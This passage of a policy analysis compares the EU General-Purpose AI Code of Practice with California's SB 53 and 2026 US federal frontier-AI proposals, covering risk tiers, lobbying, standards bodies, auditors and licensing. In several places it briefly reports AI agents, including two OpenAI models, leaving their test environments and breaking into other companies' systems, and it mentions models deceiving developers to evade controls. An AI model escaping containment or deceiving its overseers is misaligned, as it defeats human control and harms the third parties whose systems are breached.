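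2. **Analyse it.** The company tests the model, perhaps by comparing novices who use it with novices who don't. It traces how an attack could happen and estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
3. **Compare it with the tiers.** The company checks its results against the "systemic risk tiers" of capability that it has already set out in its framework.
4. **Add a safety margin.** Testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, its abilities may improve after the test, and users may get around the safeguards. The company must allow for all three.
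5. **Decide.** If the risk is acceptable, the company may proceed. If not, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, improve the safeguards and begin the assessment again.

The company then explains its decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office should normally receive by the time the model goes on sale. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and give the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report also contains the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months.

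This is considerably more than SB 53 requires. California requires a developer to describe its thresholds, while a signatory to the code must also justify them and defend each decision to release a model. But the code requires less public disclosure than SB 53, since companies have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The code also lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one. SB 1047's first version had a comparable rule based on benchmark scores. The European rule also requires that the models have no known differences that could materially increase the risk. Medical device makers do a similar check when they reuse an old analysis.

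### Where the terms come from

The table traces the chapter's main terms to their closest sources.

| Term in the code | Closest source | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Company frameworks | A document that each developer writes about its own models |
| Systemic risk tiers | Company frameworks | Capability thresholds under another name, with safeguards planned for each |
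| Systemic risk acceptance criteria | ISO | ISO's risk criteria, applied to one decision |
| Risk identification, analysis and acceptance determination | ISO | The order of steps in ISO 31000, which calls the last one "evaluation" |
| Probability and severity of harm | Product safety | The AI Act's own definition of risk |
| Safety margin | Safety engineering | An allowance for error, but without a number |
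| Near misses and root cause analysis | Safety engineering | Methods for learning from accidents |
| Model Report | Mixed | Companies already published reports on new models; the justification resembles a safety case |
| Risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | Corporate risk management | Separates the people who take risks from those who check them |

The code takes two definitions almost word for word from ISO. ISO 31000 defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". The code's glossary has "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk". The code's definition of a risk source, a factor that "alone or in combination" with others might give rise to a risk, also follows ISO's closely.

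The code mixes the companies' terms with those of standards bodies and safety engineers more than any of the American laws do. Its procedure comes from risk management, and engineers would recognise several of its precautions. But the code relies on tiers of capability, as the companies do, for deciding whether a model is too dangerous. Tiers are compulsory for the four named risks, and a company may use other acceptance criteria only for additional risks that tiers don't suit.

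This is roughly the combination that Ziosi and colleagues recommended for a future standard in October 2025. The two are similar because Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of the group that wrote the chapter. So was Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who had co-written the papers on risk thresholds and on turning the British guide's headings into law. The drafting team therefore included people who knew both vocabularies well and chose between them deliberately.

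The code includes much of what Simeon Campos found missing from the scaling policies. It requires a structured search for new risks and an estimate of probability. Its rule on when to proceed makes no exception for a company that thinks its rivals are worse. However, the estimate doesn't have to be a number. It can be a score such as "moderate" or "critical", or a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high". A company can still write "unlikely" without saying how unlikely, which was Campos's complaint about Anthropic in 2023.

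The chapter is much more precise about security. Companies must protect their models against attackers including a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one attack. The code cites a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes an attacker in nearly the same terms. So the drafters were willing to use numbers that somebody had already worked out.

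### What changed between drafts

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, already centred on a company-written Safety and Security Framework. The list of risks changed more: the first draft included large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks, while the third made only four risks compulsory and the others optional. The same four remain in the final text.

Civil society groups objected to this. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argued that the AI Act was clearly meant to make providers assess all systemic risks, and rejected the claim that the companies building products on a model were better placed to deal with some of them. The letter cited a "Hazard Taxonomy" by the engineering consortium MLCommons to show that developers could identify hazards in practice. This is one of the few times in the European debate that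 someone used an engineering term to argue for a broader law. An earlier version from CDT (2025) also cited the frameworks of Cohere, Amazon, xAI, Meta and Google, so the critics were using the companies' documents as evidence too.

They got about half of what they argued for. The final text requires companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, and mentions non-discrimination among the examples. But a company can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind without carrying out the full assessment required for biological weapons.

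The compulsory list is now much closer to the dangers in company frameworks than it was at the start. The change narrowed what companies had to do, but it also had a legal reason. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even much simpler systems can discriminate.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Providers initially decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and they must set their criteria before they decide on a release, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This prevents a company from relaxing its criteria if it finds just before a launch that its model is dangerous, but the company can still choose lenient criteria from the start.

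The code gives the companies further influence through its definition of "best practice". It defines the term as whatever is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. There are only 5 to 15 such providers. SB 1047's first version also counted practices that academic and nonprofit experts recognised.

But the code often asks for more than best practice. Companies must use at least "state of the art" methods for testing models and estimating risk. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept. An outside researcher who develops a better test can therefore raise the standard every signatory must meet.

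The larger difference from California is that the AI Office can question the tiers a company has chosen. Suppose a company sets its biological tier at the point where a model guides a novice through every step of making a weapon. California's attorney general could do little about that. The AI Office could ask how this tier keeps the risk acceptable, which the code requires the company to explain. It could also point out that the code's description of the risk begins much earlier, with "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". The company could not simply reply that it had followed its framework, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act.

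The European text uses the companies' concept of a threshold but gives a regulator some power to dispute where the threshold lies. How much this power matters depends on whether the regulator has the staff and confidence to use it.

### Access to the drafters

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, and about 1,000 participants commented on the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated how much attention each kind of participant received. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that model providers, including 15 American companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, attended special workshops with the chairs. Other workshop participants could mostly only use emojis to vote for questions and comments on an online platform.

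The Commission denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. The second claim is hard to accept entirely, because the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists provider workshops as a separate way of giving feedback. The Commission could more reasonably have argued that drafters need to ask the few companies that build frontier models what is feasible.

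Complaints continued as the deadline approached. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, described one about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access to the final stage.

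This evidence is stronger for companies' access to the drafting process than for their effect on the code. Meta was trying to change the text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". But many companies were still unhappy with the final code. On the day it appeared, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) said that it imposed "a disproportionate burden" on providers. Industry groups had also objected to outside risk assessments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, but the final text kept a requirement for independent evaluators, with exceptions.

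The drafters did not answer each accusation, but they wrote in their joint statement that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found that some civil society participants praised the openness of the process, although its speed and technical difficulty kept others out.

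As in California, the companies' lobbying came too late to explain the basic design. The framework was already in the first draft, and most of the complaints concern what happened afterwards. The companies' earlier influence was less direct. The Act requires the Commission to consider international approaches when it encourages such codes, and by 2024 the main international approach to frontier models was the text that governments and companies had agreed in Seoul.

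### Who writes the standards

A critic of the code might conclude that the EU should have waited for the standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory had investigated those as well. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the members of JTC 21, so the campaigners searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they belonged to it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) gives the results:

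| Affiliation | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All members identified | 143 | 100% |

Employees of corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the listed experts. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and the campaigners could not confirm everyone's membership.

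The Commission's account of the committee's makeup changed. In January 2025, it acknowledged that industry still had the majority and called this "a functional feature" of technical standards. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Both counts depend on what people say about themselves, and they may classify consultants differently, so a consultant listed as "independent" in one could count as corporate in the other.

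Headcounts may not matter much anyway. A member of one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. A large company can also join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert remembered a meeting where people from seven countries, who all had the same manager, expressed nearly the same opinion, which at first looked like consensus.

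Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the work for a long time, said that a standards committee often starts with an empty page and asks for contributions, and companies submit their internal policies. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," Shrishak said. Anthropic's scaling policy shaped the British guide in the same way in 2023.

A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that Colorado chose as an alternative to company frameworks, delayed the start of work on a European standard for quality management by more than a year. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and American technology companies then pressed JTC 21 to adopt it for the AI Act's rules on quality management. The Commission judged it unsuitable. Risk in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, which a company may weigh against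 profit, while risk in the AI Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, also thought that a management system standard was a poor fit for an Act about products.

So industry would still have been involved in the drafting if the vocabulary of standards had been chosen, but with a wider range of companies, including many that buy AI instead of building it, and a slower procedure with more formal votes. Small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups have EU-funded representatives who follow JTC 21's work, and someone from the small-business organisation convenes the group on risk and quality management. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard it considers too weak, as its decision on ISO/IEC 42001 shows.

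The code was written more openly than the standards. The people who wrote it put their names on it and published three drafts. JTC 21's members may not reveal who else was in a meeting without that person's consent. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration by the Commission, which had kept the standards bodies accountable and planned a meaningful review of their work. But the Ombudsman suggested several ways the Commission could encourage those bodies to be more transparent.

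The two routes may eventually merge. The code's drafters hope it will become "a starting point for global standards", and it already allows companies to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. If CEN and CENELEC write a standard for frontier models, they will probably start from the code, and standards would then use the term "capability tiers" too.

### Signatures and enforcement

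By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code, along with some smaller companies. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act, though Meta still has to comply with the Act itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their own frameworks to take account of less careful rivals, yet both have signed the code, under which they may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. They could try to include their rivals' behaviour in their criteria for acceptable risk, but they would have to justify that to the AI Office.

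Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began. The code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

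An incident in July had already shown how much the office depends on what companies tell it. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, but in July the Commission could not yet penalise anyone for failing to do so.

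The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk how they assess and reduce those risks. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

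## Federal proposals of 2026: hazard levels, licences and auditors

Members of Congress who took up frontier AI in 2026 had far more material to work from than California's drafters had in early 2024, including three years of company safety frameworks and the new state laws. By the autumn they also knew of several incidents in which AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. If the companies' terms had spread only because nothing else was ready in 2023, Congress now had a chance to drop them.

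*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes a voluntary agreement and two sets of proposals that are not bills.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Main terms | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What the government could stop |
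|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September; voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight | Voluntary control standards, due in January | Auditors hired by the companies | Nothing new |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan's new version of a July bill | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | Those organisations | Dangerous models |
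| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Safety frameworks, safety standards | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models the Commerce Secretary finds unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | New bill from Sen. Adam Schiff | Licence | The new regulator | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models released without approval |
| Sen. Maria Cantwell's principles | No bill text | Standards, continuous testing, audits | NIST | Government, third-party testers and auditors | Undecided |
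| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Proposals only | Hazard levels, examiners | NIST, national laboratories and other agencies | Examiners inside the companies | Each level would carry required safeguards |

None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control.

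### The Accord's auditors

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) announced the Accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight. In December, after meeting officials from the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

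These terms come from corporate finance, where they work because auditors compare a company's books with accounting standards that the company did not write. The Accord's auditors will be hired before the control standards are due. A standard for internal controls also covers how a company supervises its staff and decisions. It would not define how much help with a biological weapon is too much, so an auditor would probably have to use the threshold in the company's own safety framework.

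The Accord therefore leaves the companies' main concept in place without mentioning it, and the companies keep the power to define danger. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the arrangement binding.

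The choice of auditors is another weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called it a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do this work could bring it business. But the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly complained that AI safety claims still rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. It proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

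The administration has its own testing standard, but legislators and auditors can't cite it because it is unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. The administration later declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework might still influence which models companies release.

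### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The oldest of the three bills, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, drew on the state laws. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft in June. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* lists defined terms including "frontier AI framework", "large frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", all of which California had used in SB 53. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework and submit to audits by licensed "independent verification organizations".

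The draft did change some of the definitions. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, noted that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. Suppose a model helps with a thousand cyberattacks that each cause $2 million of damage. The total is $2 billion, but California's definition may not cover it, because no single attack comes near the $1 billion threshold. The federal draft could also count something as a critical safety incident before it had hurt anyone, but it left out a case that California includes, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

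Seven weeks later the section on frontier models became a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called this fast for Congress on any subject. Reusing existing definitions must have helped. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), closely follows California's, including the exception for information that anyone could find elsewhere. The bill also restored the case of the deceptive model.

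The FRONTIER Act kept the companies' term and concept, but made an important change by giving government part of the power to decide what a framework must contain. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to make rules on the minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks and would also license the auditors. If a company set its biological threshold too high, the Under Secretary could perhaps require a lower one, which no Californian official can do.

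Hashim and colleagues call Trahan's revised version the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards, yet it would let the government block a dangerous model. An official could stop a release without having told developers in advance what level of safety they had to reach. That may be enough for an emergency, but a company planning its next model would still have to rely mainly on its own thresholds.

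The revision has also lost its Republican co-leader, at least for now. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, though Trahan is still talking to him. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three December texts overrides stronger state laws, so companies would have to satisfy both levels of government. This gives federal drafters a practical reason to keep definitions close to California's.

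### Company proposals for a federal law

OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own plans in June. OpenAI's blueprint recommended "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override the states. It also proposed that CAISI, the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate models before release, but without the power to block them. Anthropic's framework proposed tests like those for aircraft, after which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

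In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's second-hand summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

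California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe to specify which risks a company must write about. Anthropic's draft would use the same numbers and nearly the same definition to limit when the government may act, and it adds the word "imminent". Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but nobody is known to be trying to make one. The risk is foreseeable, but a court might well find that it is not imminent.

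Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected the proposals it had openly advocated since June. After further criticism from safety advocates, it said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

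This is better evidence of industry influence than anything in the record of SB 1047, because here a company supplied legislative text. The company has had little visible success so far. The December bills give the government wider powers than the draft would have, and they leave stronger state laws in place.

### Standards and licences

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and draft text on 2 December. They have not yet introduced a bill, and Beyer said in November that they were still seeking advice on the text. Jacobs objected that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break into other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

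Of all these texts, the outline would shift the most power from companies to the government. It still requires developers to have safety frameworks, but a company could no longer satisfy the law just by following its own document. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators working inside the companies would test each model before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

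The SAFE draft also brings back limits on AI development, an idea that companies have been abandoning. CAISI could require developers to "specify" and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Anthropic's first scaling policy included a similar promise to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026. The draft would let a regulator limit every frontier developer at once, so that careful companies would not have to stop alone.

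Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Hashim calls the delay the draft's biggest problem, but officials would need that time to write the standards.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, so the government could stop a release by doing nothing. Independent verification organisations, rather than officials, would do the testing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also used licences, but only for auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, although federal review is still officially voluntary.

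Licensing is familiar from aviation and nuclear power, but AI companies have proposed it too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. A licence requirement settles only who makes the decision. The regulator still needs a reason to approve one model and refuse another. In the biological example, that reason would almost certainly involve what the model enables a novice to do, so the government's application form would still ask about the companies' concept.

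### A scale of hazards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy paper from November 2026, proposes the largest change in terminology. It argues that AI has no "common measuring stick", whereas nuclear facilities are sorted into hazard categories, each with required safeguards. Under the proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together write a scale of AI hazard levels and decide which safeguards each level needs. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

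The paper's scale is based on the Department of Energy's nuclear categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels also followed the biosafety levels, so the two scales have much the same design. METR lists capability thresholds, security for model weights and safeguards on deployment among the common elements of company frameworks, and a government scale would probably need all three.

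The proposed scale would not require a hazard analysis either. A developer could know its model was at the third level and still miss a fault in its monitoring that lets an attacker through.

However, the power to decide would move almost completely from companies to regulators. Two companies with equally capable models would face the same requirements, whatever their own frameworks said. Examiners would work inside the companies, as they do in large banks and nuclear plants, to check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The paper treats the scale as the foundation for everything else, because without it examiners would have no requirements to enforce and courts would have little to go on when deciding liability.

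Nuclear categories are easier to apply than AI levels would be, because an inspector can measure how much radioactive material a building holds. A model has no comparable quantity, and its measured ability depends on the test, the tools it has and the skill of the person using it. Six months is also a short time, given that NIST needed nine months for its first draft on misuse, which set no thresholds of its own.

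Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would have NIST set standards for frontier models and update them as the risks changed. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her six principles, published on 7 October. The government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. A committee aide suggested that national security experts might test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators.

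This vocabulary comes from standards, but it expresses the companies' concept. Cantwell wants "heightened review and oversight for systems that exhibit dangerous capabilities", in effect a capability threshold with NIST in charge. Earlier in 2026 she cosponsored a bill that would have NIST's AI centre develop only voluntary testing standards. Her principles leave enforcement undecided, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. The principles may matter more after January, when she could become the committee's chair.

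### Who would write the measures

In September a coalition of 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding safety standards set by the government, not by AI companies. It also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. The coalition cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts, and said companies could not be trusted to set the rules. One signer, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had earlier sponsored SB 1047, a bill based partly on the companies' promises.

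The main objection is that nobody yet knows how to write such standards. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology raised it in June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a detailed reading of OpenAI's blueprint. Khan pointed out that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and that even tests for biological and cyber capabilities lack agreed methods. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring. Khan also noted that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

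The SAFE draft, the hazard scale and Cantwell's principles all depend on the same missing measures. If officials have to learn from the companies how to test models, the companies could shape a government standard much as they shaped the state laws. Khan, who was not writing about the December bills, warned that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party.

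But the objection is a weaker reason to leave the standards to the companies, because they lack agreed measures too. Khan also regarded joint development as optional. The government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise, and it could acquire the model access, testing methods and staff that it lacks. With only about five frontier laboratories to examine, a government assessor might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

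If a licensing law took effect before anyone had agreed on the tests, officials would have to approve or refuse models largely by instinct. The SAFE draft might allow evaluators to work inside the companies first, so they could learn how the models behave before writing binding rules. Changing those rules would take time, because federal agencies normally have to consult the public and give reasons. Khan thought this slowness useful, because open consultation helps keep companies from capturing the standard and lets them plan ahead.

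Khan did find one part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could enact quickly, the duty to publish safety frameworks and reports. Khan listed the companies' own frameworks, SB 53 and the European Code of Practice as existing templates.
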